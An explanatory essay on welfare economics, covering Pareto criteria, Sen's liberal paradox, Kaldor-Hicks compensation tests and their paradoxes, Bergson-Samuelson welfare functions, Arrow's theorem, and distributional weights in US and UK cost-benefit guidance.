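Under the Pareto principle, one state of society is better than another if everyone prefers it. In a broader version, it is also better if some people prefer it and nobody prefers the other. Unlike the definition of a Pareto optimum, these are claims about what is better. CORE Econ's *Evaluating outcomes*, part of a current textbook, tells students that describing an outcome involves facts while evaluating it involves values, and presents the Pareto criterion as a way to evaluate outcomes.

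People dispute even this mild-sounding principle. An egalitarian may see no improvement in a change that gives a billionaire another million and leaves everyone else as they were. Other critics think that some preferences, such as a wish to see a neighbour humiliated, should not count even if nobody objects to them.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen criticised the habit of treating an optimum as good enough. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), he observed that an economy can be Pareto optimal while some people starve and others live in luxury, if nobody can help the starving without taking something from the rich. He wrote that such a society could be "perfectly disgusting". Ben, with his tenth of an apple and tenth of a loaf, is a smaller example. A defender of the Pareto principle can accept this, because the principle is only that Pareto improvements are good. It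 doesn't imply that a society with none left to make is good. Sen's other argument from the same year is more serious for the defender, because it concerns a change that everyone wants.

### The prude, the lewd reader and the book

Critics of majority voting often call it illiberal, because a majority could decide what colour you paint your own walls. Sen's *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) showed that following unanimous preferences can be illiberal too.

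His example involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel then notorious for its sex scenes, and two people, a prude and a lewd reader. Either the prude reads it, or the lewd reader does, or nobody does. The prude would most like nobody to read it. Failing that, he would rather read it himself than expose the lewd reader to it. The lewd reader would enjoy the book, but he would enjoy even more the thought of the prude having to read it. His last choice is for nobody to read it.

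Sen assumes a very modest liberalism, in which each person has the final say over at least one personal choice. Here the prude and the lewd reader each choose between reading the book themselves and nobody reading it.

| Options compared | Prude prefers | Lewd reader prefers | Rule that applies | Better for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prude reads, or nobody reads | Nobody reads | Prude reads | The prude's liberty | Nobody reads |
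| Lewd reader reads, or nobody reads | Nobody reads | Lewd reader reads | The lewd reader's liberty | Lewd reader reads |
| Prude reads, or lewd reader reads | Prude reads | Prude reads | Pareto principle | Prude reads |

The ranking is circular, so whichever option society chooses, another ranks above it. It is better for nobody to read the book than for the prude to read it, better for the lewd reader to read it than for nobody to, and better for the prude to read it than for the lewd reader to. If each person decides for himself whether to read the book, the lewd reader reads it and the prude does not, but both would prefer the reverse. Respecting their liberty therefore leads to a state that is not a Pareto optimum.

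The same problem can arise with any four options, w, x, y and z, not just with choices about this book. Suppose one person has the right to decide between x and y, and another between z and w. The first ranks the options w, x, y, z from best to worst, and the second ranks them y, z, w, x. Respecting the first person's right puts x above y. Both prefer y to z, so the Pareto principle puts y above z. Respecting the second person's right puts z above w, and both prefer w to x, so w goes above x. Every option is then below another, so none is best. Therefore, no rule can respect both people's rights, follow unanimous preferences and always find a best option, whatever people prefer.

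Following unanimous preferences cannot by itself produce a circular ranking if each person's ranking is consistent, since people who all prefer x to y and y to z also all prefer x to z. *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (2025) argues that a slightly broader rule can, namely that society should follow everyone else when a single person has no interest in the matter. It concludes that economists need to limit or modify the Pareto principle significantly.

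Some of Sen's critics think that he misdescribed liberty. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that people use their rights to settle some features of the world, and that any social ranking applies only to what remains open. The rights themselves do not rank states of society. *Lewd and Prude*, a 2009 post on the blog Crooked Timber, similarly complains that Sen's liberalism sounds like "an attempt to produce a bunch of Millian poster children", after the philosopher John Stuart Mill. On this view, a liberal objects to forcing the prude to read the book but not to his reading it. Describing liberty this way removes the contradictory ranking but not the conflict between liberty and efficiency, because two people who exercise their rights separately may still end up in a state that both like less than another.

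They could avoid that outcome by agreeing that the prude will read the book and the lewd reader won't. Each then gives up a right voluntarily. But the deal is difficult to enforce, because once it is made, the prude would rather not read the book and the lewd reader would rather read it too. Somebody would have to check what each of them does in private, and a liberal might reasonably prefer the inefficient outcome to this monitoring.

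Another reply limits which preferences count. The economist Kotaro Suzumura showed that the conflict disappears if even one person asks society to ignore any of his preferences that clash with other people's rights. If the lewd reader stops insisting that the prude should read the book, the two no longer share a preference that society must act on under the Pareto principle. Accepting this solution means giving up the idea that society should satisfy every preference that everyone shares, whatever its content.

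Claude Hillinger and Victoria Lapham, two early critics, proposed limiting liberty instead, so that people are free to act only if nobody else objects. Sen answered that this kind of liberalism could never conflict with the Pareto principle because it demands nothing beyond what the principle already does. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell later derived a similar conflict between the Pareto principle and ideas of fairness and took it as a reason to give up fairness, whereas Sen had taken his own result as a reason to doubt that the Pareto principle always holds. The proofs show that the principles conflict, but anyone choosing which to give up has to judge which matters more.

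## Counting a change as a gain if the winners could compensate the losers

Most policies hurt somebody, so economists can seldom judge them by the Pareto criterion alone. Hicks explained that almost any reform in a market economy changes some prices, and a price change helps people on one side of the market and harms people on the other. If grain becomes cheaper, people who eat bread gain and people who own wheat fields lose.

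### Harrod, Kaldor and the Corn Laws

In 1938 the Oxford economist Roy Harrod illustrated the problem with the Corn Laws, the British restrictions on imported grain that Parliament repealed in 1846. Economists had long advocated free trade in grain, but repeal harmed landowners, so it was not a Pareto improvement. Harrod argued that an economist could call it a gain for the whole community only by treating the people affected as equal in some sense, and Robbins had denied that science could justify this. If Robbins was right, Harrod wrote, "the economist as an advisor is completely stultified" (quoted on the HET Website).

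Nicholas Kaldor replied in 1939 that nobody needed to compare the landowners' losses with other people's gains. It was enough to show that the rest of the community could fully compensate the landowners and still be better off. Suppose repeal was worth ten million pounds a year to people who bought bread and cost landowners seven million. If the government had taxed the bread buyers eight million and given it to the landowners, both groups would have been better off than under the Corn Laws. Kaldor counted repeal as an improvement because such a payment was possible, even if nobody made it. Scarantino, in *On the Role of Values in Economic Science*, quotes his view that whether to pay was a political question on which "the economist, qua economist, could hardly pronounce an opinion".

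Hicks adopted this compensation test later the same year, but he worried more about the losers. Past reformers had seldom compensated anyone, he wrote, and progress had left "a roll of victims, sufficient to give all sound policy a bad name". He did not think that losers should always receive compensation, since some had taken a risk they should have foreseen. But he advised economists to consider each reform together with a way of paying for its losses, and to count any harm the necessary taxes would do to production. He expected that some reforms with small gains would then not be worth making.

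Kemp and Pezanis-Christou (1999), in *Pareto's compensation principle*, show that Pareto argued in 1894 that compensation should count only if somebody actually pays it. But some historians credit him with an early version of the test, which requires only that compensation be possible.

Irwin and Chepeliev, in *The Economic Consequences of Sir Robert Peel*, estimate that repealing the Corn Laws hurt the top 10 percent of earners and helped the other 90 percent, who spent a larger share of their income on food. Someone who thinks a pound matters more to a labourer than to a landowner has another reason to welcome repeal. Kaldor's test leaves that reason out, so a reform that moved the same sums from labourers to landowners could pass just as easily.

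### Scitovsky's reversal

In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky showed that the test can give contradictory results. Suppose Adam and Eve share some apples and loaves. Adam gives a bundle two points for each apple and one for each loaf, while Eve gives it one for each apple and two for each loaf. The scores are again ordinal, so Adam's cannot be compared with Eve's. Society must choose between state x, with ten apples and four loaves, and state y, with four apples and ten loaves.

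| Division | Adam has | Eve has | Adam's score | Eve's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State x | 4 apples | 6 apples, 4 loaves | 8 | 14 |
| State y | 4 apples, 6 loaves | 4 loaves | 14 | 8 |
| Another way to share y's goods | 4 apples, 1 loaf | 9 loaves | 9 | 18 |
| Another way to share x's goods | 8 apples | 2 apples, 4 loaves | 16 | 10 |

Moving from x to y helps Adam and hurts Eve. But Adam could then give Eve five loaves, which would leave them with scores of 9 and 18, both better off than in x. The move therefore passes Kaldor's test. Moving back from y to x helps Eve and hurts Adam, but Eve could then give Adam four apples, which would leave them with scores of 16 and 10, both better off than in y. The move back also passes, so by Kaldor's test each state is better than the other.

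This happens because the better collection of goods depends on how well Adam is to do. If he is to score below 12, y's goods leave more for Eve. If he is to score above 12, x's goods leave more for her, because x has more of the apples that Adam likes. Adam scores only 8 in x, so y's goods would serve the two of them better there, but he scores 14 in y, where x's goods would serve them better.

Encyclopedia.com's survey of welfare economics compares the paradox to a familiar problem with price indexes. At each state's own prices, the other state's goods are worth more. In x, Eve has both goods and would swap one loaf for two apples, so a loaf must cost twice as much as an apple. If apples cost one dollar, x's goods are worth 18 dollars and y's are worth 24. In y, Adam has both goods and would swap one apple for two loaves, so the prices are reversed, and x's goods are worth 24 dollars and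 y's 18.

Scitovsky proposed a double test. A change is an improvement only if it passes Kaldor's test and the reverse change fails it. Under this rule, neither x nor y is better than the other.

The double test removes this contradiction but not the influence of the existing distribution. Suppose society moves from x to a state with the same goods as y, but Adam gets only two apples and Eve gets everything else, so their scores are 4 and 22. This change passes the double test because the new goods could be shared so that both people are better off than in x, while x's goods could not give Eve more than 18 however they were shared. Yet Adam's score has halved, and society has the same goods as in y, which was no better than x.

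Paul Samuelson concluded in 1950 that the comparison should cover every possible way of sharing each collection of goods. By his standard, y's goods are better only if, for any score that Adam might have, they allow Eve a higher score than x's goods would. Here they do so only when Adam's score is below 12, so the standard ranks neither collection above the other. It does rank a collection with more of every good above a smaller one, but most policies produce more of some goods and less of others, as repealing the Corn Laws did, so it often cannot rank their results. Even a rise in real national income, which measures total output at fixed prices, is not enough to meet the standard.

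Lozada (2021) proves that a change can pass Kaldor's test even if it makes everyone worse off. Suppose Adam and Eve move from x to a state with eleven apples and five loaves, where Adam gets one apple and all the loaves and Eve gets the other ten apples. Adam's score falls to 7 and Eve's to 10. The change still passes, because giving Adam five apples and Eve everything else would raise their scores to 10 and 16. In practice, they would probably trade some apples for loaves, but the example shows that Kaldor's test depends on how the goods could be divided rather than on who actually has them.

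### Adding up gains in money

In practice, economists apply the test by estimating each person's gain or loss in money and adding up the results. They rarely look for a particular set of payments. The estimates require a precise measure of gains and losses, which Hicks supplied in the early 1940s.

A person's compensating variation is the amount of money that, after a change, would cancel its effect on them. If the price of oranges falls from six cents to four, it is the most that someone would pay for the right to buy at four cents. If the price rises from six cents to nine, it is the least they would accept to put up with the higher price, and economists count it as negative. In symbols, let v(p, m) be the highest position on a person's own ranking that they can reach with income m at prices p. If prices and income change to p′ and m′, the compensating variation, CV, satisfies

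v(p′, m′ − CV) = v(p, m).

This gives a sound measure of whether one person gains, because it is positive exactly when that person prefers the new situation. But Robin Boadway proved in 1974 that a positive sum over all the people affected does not guarantee that the winners could compensate the losers.

An example with Adam and Eve shows why. This time they always have ten apples and ten loaves between them, so any change only redistributes the goods. At first Adam has five apples, and Eve has the other five and all ten loaves. Adam scores 10 and Eve scores 25. Then the government transfers five apples and five loaves from Eve to Adam, so Adam scores 25 and Eve scores 10. Only Adam now has both goods, so an apple costs twice as much as a loaf, say two dollars and one dollar.

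Adam's goods are now worth 25 dollars. At these prices he could regain his old score of 10 with 10 dollars, so his compensating variation is 15 dollars. Eve's five loaves are worth 5 dollars. To regain her old score of 25, she would need twelve and a half loaves, which would cost 12.50 dollars, so her compensating variation is minus 7.50 dollars. The total gain is 7.50 dollars, although both divisions are Pareto optima and nobody has produced anything. If the government transfers the goods back, the total gain is again 7.50 dollars.

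Adam cannot compensate Eve and keep the difference. If he gave her $7.50, she would try to buy twelve and a half loaves, but there are only ten. The calculation assumes each person can buy any amount at the new prices, which is reasonable for one shopper in a large city but not for everybody at once.

Boadway's example reflects a general result. According to Allan Feldman's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson later proved that the sum of compensating variations is never negative when an economy moves from one efficient state to another. The sum is usually positive if relative prices change and people respond by buying more of what has become cheaper.

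Adding up the gains is consistent in some special cases, such as when a change leaves relative prices as they were, or when everyone has the same tastes and would spend their money in the same proportions whether rich or poor. A new footbridge in a large country comes close to the first case, but the repeal of the Corn Laws does not, because its purpose was to make grain cheaper relative to other things. Feldman writes that applied economists have to hope that changes in relative prices are small and "make a leap of faith". The resulting error is minor for a footbridge, but if a reform transforms a country's prices, the sign of the total may be meaningless.

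### Why a payment that nobody makes might matter

These contradictions are a problem for a general ranking of policies, but many policies don't raise them. For those policies, it can be a fact that the winners could compensate the losers. Little pointed out in 1950 that an economist who recommends a policy for this reason adds the value judgement that such changes are worth making. He thought a reform should also lead to a satisfactory distribution. Scarantino quotes a 1978 survey by John Chipman and James Moore that called the new welfare economics "a failure" judged by its aim of giving advice without value judgements.

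A defender can accept this and argue that the value judgement is a good one. Hicks suggested in 1941 that if a community consistently chose reforms that passed the test, almost everyone would probably be better off after enough time. Suppose each reform gives one of two people three dollars and costs the other person two dollars, and that chance decides who gains. Over ten such reforms, each person can expect to win five times and lose five times, gaining five dollars in total. Paying compensation every time would be expensive, and both might sensibly agree to do without it.

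This argument works only if chance decides who loses each time. Someone who loses every time will be 20 dollars poorer after ten reforms. The economist A. Radomysler raised this possibility in 1946, warning that constant use of the test might reduce the purchasing power of the poor. One reason to expect such a bias is that the test measures gains by what people would pay. Rich people can pay more, so projects that benefit them will pass more easily. Losses can also be too large to average out. A farmer bankrupted by one reform may never recover enough to benefit from the next nine.

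Another defence is that governments can deal with distribution through taxes. Yew-Kwang Ng (2007), in *Happiness, Cardinal Utility and Interpersonal Comparison*, an essay in Chinese, calls this treating "a dollar as a dollar". Economists should add up gains in money without giving anyone's dollars extra weight, and the government should help the poor through taxes and transfers. (Other economists prefer to give poor people's dollars more weight in the sum.)

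Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued for this division of labour in 1994. Suppose courts tried to help the poor by making rich drivers pay more than the damage they cause. Rich people would then drive too cautiously, and everyone would have slightly less reason to become rich. An income tax that took the same amount from the rich would discourage earning to the same extent, but without distorting anybody's driving. The government could therefore help the poor with less distortion by using the income tax instead of the courts.

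This is a good reason to choose taxes over badly designed laws if the government does adjust the taxes, but Kaldor's test doesn't require it to. An income tax also takes no account of why people earn what they do, so it cannot fully compensate the particular workers who lose their jobs when a tariff ends. Lozada notes that the US constitution requires the government to compensate people when it takes their property, but that no similar clause protects people who lose their jobs because of a government decision. He suggests that this reflects who held political power when the clause was written.

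Even with the division of labour, someone must still compare people's welfare. Ng accepts that governments must do this when they decide how progressive the income tax should be. Scitovsky's example adds another difficulty, which is that Adam and Eve cannot first decide whether to produce mostly apples or mostly loaves and settle the distribution later, because the better choice depends on the distribution.

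### Posner, Dworkin and the value of wealth

Richard Posner, an American legal scholar who later became a judge, applied this way of thinking to law. In *Economic Analysis of Law* (1973), he argued that many legal rules promote efficiency, whether or not judges intend them to. He later defended wealth maximisation as an ethical standard for the law. He defined wealth as the total value of everything in society, where a thing's value is what its owner would sell it for or what someone else would pay for it, whichever is greater. A rule that moves things to the people who would pay the most for them therefore increases wealth.

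Posner's best argument appealed to consent. Suppose drivers had to choose between two rules for who pays after an accident, before they knew whether they would be injured. Under one rule, victims would receive compensation less often, but the total cost of accidents, insurance and lawsuits would be lower. Most drivers might choose this rule because it would save them money every year. A driver who was later injured and received nothing would already have been compensated through lower premiums.

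This is plausible for people who face similar risks, but much less so for landowners in 1846, who already knew that repeal would hurt them. Even for the drivers, the argument shows only that they would have agreed if asked, not that they actually did.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin attacked the standard itself in *Is Wealth a Value?* (1980). In his example, Derek owns a book that he would sell for two dollars, and Amartya would pay three dollars for it. A tyrant takes the book from Derek and gives it to Amartya without payment. Society is now a dollar wealthier in Posner's sense. Dworkin adds that Derek is poor and sick, that the book is one of his few comforts, and that he would sell it only because he needs medicine. Amartya is rich and would pay three dollars on the small chance that he will read it one day.

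Most people would say that the transfer made things worse. A defender of Posner could reply that the extra wealth is good but Derek's loss outweighs it. Dworkin disagreed, because he thought the extra wealth was not an improvement in any respect.

Posner's supporters can answer that wealth pays for medicine, schools and most other things that people value. This is true of a country's wealth in general, and it is a reason for governments to care about wealth. But on this argument wealth is a means to other ends, so someone who recommends a particular increase in wealth must still show that it serves those ends, and the tyrant's transfer plainly doesn't serve them.

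They can also point out that allowing such transfers by law would make people poorer in the long run, because owners would spend their time guarding their books. That is a good objection to legalising theft, but it does not explain what is wrong with a single transfer that nobody else hears about. Lozada observes that if thefts had no effect on anyone's incentives, a rich man who stole a poor man's coat would pass the compensation test whenever he could have paid the owner's price. A poor man who stole a coat to keep warm would fail it if he could not have afforded one.

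### Paying the losers

Rothbard thought the test failed before these ethical questions arose. In *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, he argued that economists who judge policies are comparing actual states of society, in which people who lose and are not compensated are still losers, even if the winners could have paid them. Harrod, whose remarks had prompted Kaldor's test, eventually reached a similar conclusion. According to Boianovsky's *Optimum saving and growth* (2015), he thought the test could not be applied where a change altered the distribution of income and compensation was impracticable. Unlike Rothbard, who refused to compare people's satisfactions, Harrod called himself "an unrepentant believer" in doing so.

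Rothbard's objection succeeds against the claim that a merely possible payment makes society better off. If bread buyers could compensate landowners but do not, the landowners have not gained in any sense, and any claim about total welfare has to weigh their loss against other people's gains. Kaldor introduced the test to avoid that comparison.

Rothbard went further and argued that nobody could carry out the compensation. The right amount depends on how each loser ranks money against what they have lost. He thought people reveal this only by choosing, and someone who receives a cheque from the government has not chosen anything. Questionnaires would not help, because people who expect to be paid for their losses have a reason to exaggerate them. The scheme would also fail if even one person declared that no sum could make up for the change.

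Exaggeration is a serious practical problem, but the point about knowledge is too strong if it means that nobody can make a reasonable estimate. If a new road forces a shopkeeper to move, the cost of the move and the income lost in the meantime are good evidence of how much compensation the shopkeeper needs, and an official can add a generous margin. This would not convince Rothbard, who wanted proof that no one was worse off. When a project needs only a few people's land, the builder can get something closer to such proof by letting them refuse to sell. But then every transaction is an ordinary purchase, and the compensation test is unnecessary. A government cannot let each person refuse a reform that changes the price of bread for millions of people.

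Requiring actual payment also has an odd consequence, which the Chicago economist George Stigler raised in 1943. A law against burglary makes burglars worse off, so if a change counts as an improvement only after everyone who loses from it has been compensated, society must compensate burglars before it can call the law an improvement. Encyclopedia.com's survey answers that compensation is relevant only where the law takes neither party's side. For example, if everyone has a right to peace and quiet, an airline legally barred from flying over a rich suburb has no claim to compensation, even if the residents could easily afford to pay. Somebody therefore has to decide what people are entitled to before an economist can work out who should be compensated.

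## Stating the values first and then computing the optimum

Kaldor and Hicks wanted to rank policies without comparing one person's welfare with another's. Abram Bergson had taken the opposite approach in 1938, a year before they published their tests. He thought that economists who want to identify a single best state of society should turn the values they are using into an explicit rule. Paul Samuelson developed the idea in *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947).

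The rule is a social welfare function, which ranks whole states of society. In its most general form it is

W = W(x₁, x₂, …, x_N),

where each x is something about society that might matter, such as how much bread Ann eats or how many hours Ben works. A higher W means a better state, and only the order of the numbers counts. Samuelson said that the function could express the ethics of a benevolent despot, a complete egotist or a misanthrope.

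Most economists use a narrower, individualistic form:

W = w(U₁, U₂, …, U_J).

Here each U is one person's utility, and W rises whenever one person's utility rises and nobody else's falls. This condition excludes the misanthrope's values and builds in the Pareto principle. The best attainable state must then be a Pareto optimum, because any Pareto improvement would raise W.

The utilities can still be ordinal. Adding Ann's and Ben's numbers gave a different answer once square roots replaced them, but a social welfare function avoids this problem. If someone replaces Ann's numbers with their square roots, the economist can rewrite w to square them first, and the ranking of states stays the same. The comparison between Ann and Ben is part of w, not of the numbers.

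### One choice, three optima

Suppose a government can adopt one of three plans, which affect only Clare and Joe. Each person cares only about their own income, given here in thousands of dollars.

| Plan | Clare's income | Joe's income | Sum | Product | Lower income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 100 | 10 | 110 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Mixed | 60 | 30 | 90 | 1,800 | 30 |
| Level | 40 | 35 | 75 | 1,400 | 35 |

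All three plans are Pareto optimal, because switching between any two makes either Clare or Joe poorer. The growth plan is best if social welfare is the sum of their incomes, the mixed plan if it is the product, and the level plan if it is the lower of the two. The figures in the table are a matter of arithmetic, but choosing which column to use is an ethical decision. Samuelson wrote that the choice of ends is "decidedly not a scientific question of economics".

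An obvious objection is that an economist who advises the government to maximise social welfare has not ranked any of these plans above another until somebody chooses the social welfare function.

Samuelson replied that economists can study the consequences of values they do not share. For example, they can work out how Robinson Crusoe should run his island to satisfy his own odd preferences, without adopting them. Hands notes that Samuelson also conceded that the theorems of welfare economics are not "meaningful" in his technical sense, because they follow from assumptions that no data could refute.

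This shows that the work is legitimate, but it doesn't answer the charge that the work is empty. A better answer is that the framework rules some things out even before anyone chooses a function. Under every individualistic function, a state cannot be the best attainable if a Pareto improvement on it is still possible. No function can rank each of two states above the other, as Kaldor's test did with Adam and Eve, because two numbers cannot each be larger than the other. But the objection is right about the three plans, since the framework cannot identify the best one until someone supplies the values.

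Bergson thought the values should be those prevailing in the community under study, since otherwise the results would be irrelevant to it. This works if the community agrees. If Clare's neighbours judge outcomes by the sum and Joe's judge them by the lower income, someone needs a way to combine their views.

### Arrow's theorem

In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), Arrow asked whether any rule could turn people's rankings into a satisfactory ranking for society. He began with a well-known problem with majority voting. Suppose three voters rank disarmament, cold war and hot war. The first prefers them in that order, the second ranks them cold war, hot war, disarmament, and the third ranks them hot war, disarmament, cold war. Majorities then prefer disarmament to cold war, cold war to hot war, and hot war to disarmament.

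Arrow proved that the problem is not limited to majority voting. He looked for a rule that takes everyone's rankings and produces one complete and consistent ranking for society. He required it to meet five conditions:

- It works for every combination of rankings that people might hold.
- If an option moves up in someone's ranking and nothing else changes, it does not move down in society's.
- Society's choice among a set of options depends only on how people rank those options.
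- The rule never settles a comparison in advance, regardless of what people want.
- Nobody is a dictator, meaning a person whose every preference automatically becomes society's.

If there are at least two people and three options, no rule meets all five.

The condition that only the available options count is the least familiar. Arrow illustrated it with a voting method that clubs often use. Each of three voters gives four points to their favourite candidate, three to their second choice, two to their third and one to their last. Two voters rank the candidates x, y, z, w, and the other ranks them z, w, x, y. Candidate x wins with ten points to z's eight. If y dies and the voters score the remaining three candidates from three points down to one, x and z tie with seven points each. Removing y changes the result from a win for x to a tie, even though every voter ranked x above y.

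The proof is short for two people. Arrow first showed that his conditions imply the Pareto principle, so if Clare and Joe both prefer x to y, society must too. Now suppose that society puts x above y whenever Clare prefers x and Joe prefers y. If Clare ranks the options in the order x, y, z and Joe ranks them y, z, x, society puts x above y by this assumption, and y above z because both prefer y. To be consistent, it must put x above z, although Joe prefers z. Only their rankings of x and z may affect this comparison, so society must put x above z whenever Clare prefers x and Joe prefers z. Similar steps extend Clare's power to every pair of options, which makes her a dictator.

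The same argument applies to Joe, so neither can get their way when they disagree, and society must treat the two options as equally good. Suppose Clare ranks three options x, y, z and Joe ranks them z, x, y. They disagree about x and z, and about y and z, so society must rank all three equally. But both prefer x to y, so society must also rank x above y, which is a contradiction.

Arrow accepted that his conditions were value judgements and that people could question them.

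### What a ranking leaves out

Arrow had assumed that nobody can measure utility in any way that matters for welfare economics, so his rule uses only each person's ranking of the options. Sen argued that this excludes the information people need to judge such conflicts.

Clare ranks the three plans growth, mixed, level, and Joe ranks them the other way round. Suppose the level plan now gives Clare 59 and Joe 60. Neither changes their ranking, but the level plan now has the highest sum of incomes, the highest product and the highest income for the poorer person. A rule that uses only the two rankings must still give the same result as before.

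In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*, Sen showed that measuring the strength of each person's preferences does not avoid Arrow's impossibility result if nobody can compare those strengths between people. But if someone can tell who is worse off, a rule that favours the worse-off person can satisfy Arrow's other requirements. So can adding up utilities, if someone can compare one person's gain with another's loss. A social welfare function needs such comparisons, whether or not they are factual.

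Sen also pointed out that a rule based only on preferences ignores facts such as who is poor. If three people divide a cake by majority vote and each wants as much as possible, two of them can always vote to take some from the third. The vote goes the same way whether the third person is the richest or the poorest.

### Whether the theorem applies to Bergson

Little, Bergson and Samuelson denied that Arrow had refuted Bergson. A Bergson function ranks states of society given the preferences people actually have. Arrow's theorem concerns a rule that must also work for preferences they might have had, and must treat these cases consistently. Little argued in 1952 that if people's tastes change, the new social ranking need not resemble the old one.

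Arrow had anticipated part of this. He described his rule as a way of choosing which Bergson function to apply. He said that his rule uses people's values, including their views about fairness, whereas Bergson's function uses their tastes for their own consumption. But he thought the formal difference was "not too important", because there is no sharp line between tastes and values. For example, the pleasure of seeing a neighbour's tidy lawn is much like the pleasure of tending one's own.

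In 1976 Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, and separately Robert Parks, proved versions of the theorem for a single set of preferences. Their proofs required that if people divide in the same way over two pairs of options, society must decide both pairs in the same way. Samuelson rejected this condition the following year. Suppose Clare has a hundred chocolates and Joe has none, and society thinks it better to move one chocolate to Joe. Clare loses and Joe gains. Moving Clare's last chocolate to Joe would also make her lose and him gain, so under the condition society must approve of that too. An ethical rule that takes into account how many chocolates each person has will, and should, violate the condition.

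Samuelson was right that Bergson functions can exist. Multiplying Clare's and Joe's incomes, for instance, produces a consistent ranking. But Arrow's result is a serious problem for Bergson's proposal to take the values from the community. If people rank states of society differently and the economist knows only their rankings, no method of combining them meets Arrow's conditions. The economist must give up one of the conditions, find more information or let a particular person choose the function.

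### Weighting dollars

Governments that use this approach usually apply it through distributional weights, which count a dollar to one person as worth more or less than a dollar to another. The standard formula is

weight = (reference income ÷ person's income)^e.

The reference income is usually the national median. The exponent e is called the elasticity of marginal utility. If income rises by 1 percent, the value of an extra dollar falls by about e percent.

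Suppose a policy gives 1,000 dollars to someone who earns 100,000 and costs 500 dollars to someone who earns 10,000. Without weights, the total is a gain of 500 dollars. With a reference income of 50,000 and an exponent of 1, the richer person's dollars count for 0.5 each and the poorer person's for 5. The gain is then worth 500 and the loss 2,500, so the total is minus 2,000. With an exponent of 1.4, the total is about minus 4,380. The total becomes negative once the exponent exceeds about 0.3, and the reference income affects only its size.

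The formula comes from a family of social welfare functions that add up

y^(1 − e) ÷ (1 − e)

for each person's income y, or the logarithm of y if e is 1. An exponent of 0 gives the sum of incomes. An exponent of 1 ranks states in the same way as the product, and as the exponent grows without limit, the ranking approaches the one based on the lowest income. For Clare and Joe, the growth plan is best if the exponent is below about 0.48, the level plan is best if it is above about 3.4, and the mixed plan is best in between. (For changes this large, an economist should use the function itself, because each weight gives the value of one more dollar at a person's present income.)

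### Circular A-4 and the Green Book

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells federal agencies how to analyse proposed regulations in Circular A-4. In the 2003 version, OMB asks agencies to use totals in which every dollar counts the same and to describe separately who gains and who loses. In November 2023, under President Biden, OMB issued a version that let agencies use the weighting formula, with a recommended exponent of 1.4. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025) notes that agencies still had to publish traditional estimates.

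Viscusi (2024), in *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not...*, applied the formula to household incomes, using a median of $75,000. A dollar would count as $4.66 for a household with an income of $25,000, about 25 cents for one with $200,000, and less than 3 cents for one with $1 million. If median-income households paid for a project that benefited only households with incomes of $25,000, the project would pass even if its benefits were only 22 percent of its costs.

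Supporters of weights argue that weighting makes each dollar in the total represent the same amount of welfare. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) makes this argument, and *Efficiency vs Welfare in Benefit-Cost Analysis* adds that the old method could favour highly inequitable projects that fail to maximise welfare.

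Viscusi's best objection is that a weighted analysis can recommend an expensive way of helping people. Suppose a family earns 25,000 dollars and owns a house worth the same amount. With the weights, the government could justify spending 116,400 dollars from median households to save the house from a flood. It could instead let the house flood and pay the family 70,700 dollars. The family would then be 45,700 dollars better off than if it had kept the house, and the median households would save the same amount. This is a good reason to compare such projects with cash payments, but a weaker one if the government will not pay the cash, because then the family just loses its house.

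Viscusi also objected that the weights expressed the values of Biden's OMB rather than society's, and predicted that any Republican or centrist Democratic administration would drop them. On 31 January 2025 President Trump ordered OMB to restore the 2003 version of Circular A-4. OMB did so in February, and US agencies have used that version since. In April OMB's director also restored the 1992 version of the companion guidance on federal programmes (Vought 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

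The British government still uses weights. In the current edition of HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the exponent is 1.3, and officials first adjust incomes for household size and make-up. They must show weighted and unweighted estimates side by side. If a proposal aims to redistribute income or would have highly significant effects on its distribution, they must also estimate the proposal's effect on the welfare of different groups.

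The Treasury describes 1.3 as an estimate based on international evidence, but its *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* uses 1.0 for the same elasticity when comparing costs and benefits in different years, and cites studies that put it at 1.3 and 1.5. Better evidence might narrow this range. But even an exact measurement of how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer would not show that a government should add up their satisfactions. Someone who thinks the worst-off have a special claim to help would choose a higher exponent, and someone who thinks people are entitled to whatever they earn might reject weights altogether.

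Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, would rather leave such judgements to politicians. He reviewed the 2023 draft for OMB and objected that a weighted total combines two questions, whether a regulation is efficient and whether its effects on distribution are acceptable. He prefers to report an unweighted total and show separately who gains and who loses. This lets readers apply their own values, but only if they look at both parts. Anyone who approves a policy because its unweighted total is positive has in effect chosen an exponent of 0.

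### Separating efficiency from redistribution

Recent work makes this separation precise. Eduardo Dávila and Andreas Schaab, in *Welfare Assessments with Heterogeneous Individuals*, first circulated in 2022, start from a social welfare function and split its verdict on a policy into efficiency and redistribution. In a simple case with no risk and only one period, let g be each person's gain in money and ω their weight, scaled so that the average weight is 1. Then

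Σωg = Σg + Σ(ω − 1)g.

The first sum on the right is efficiency, the same total that economists use in compensation tests. The second is redistribution, which is positive if the gains go mainly to people with high weights. For policies that unfold over time, Dávila and Schaab also separate out the efficiency gains from sharing risk and from shifting consumption between years.

In the earlier case, where the richer person gains 1,000 dollars and the poorer one loses 500, the efficiency component is 500 dollars whatever the exponent. With an exponent of 1, the redistribution component is minus 1,227 dollars, so the weighted total is minus 727. With an exponent of 1.4, the redistribution component is minus 1,385 dollars and the total is minus 885. People who disagree about the exponent can therefore agree on the efficiency figure and see exactly how much their disagreement changes the total.

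However, the efficiency figure depends on the unit of measurement, as Kjell Arne Brekke pointed out about cost-benefit analysis in 1997. Suppose both people work 2,000 hours a year, so that one earns 50 dollars an hour and the other 5, and each values an hour of their time at their wage. The richer person's gain is then worth 20 hours and the poorer person's loss is worth 100, so efficiency measured in hours is minus 80. It was positive when measured in dollars, although the policy and both people's preferences are the same.

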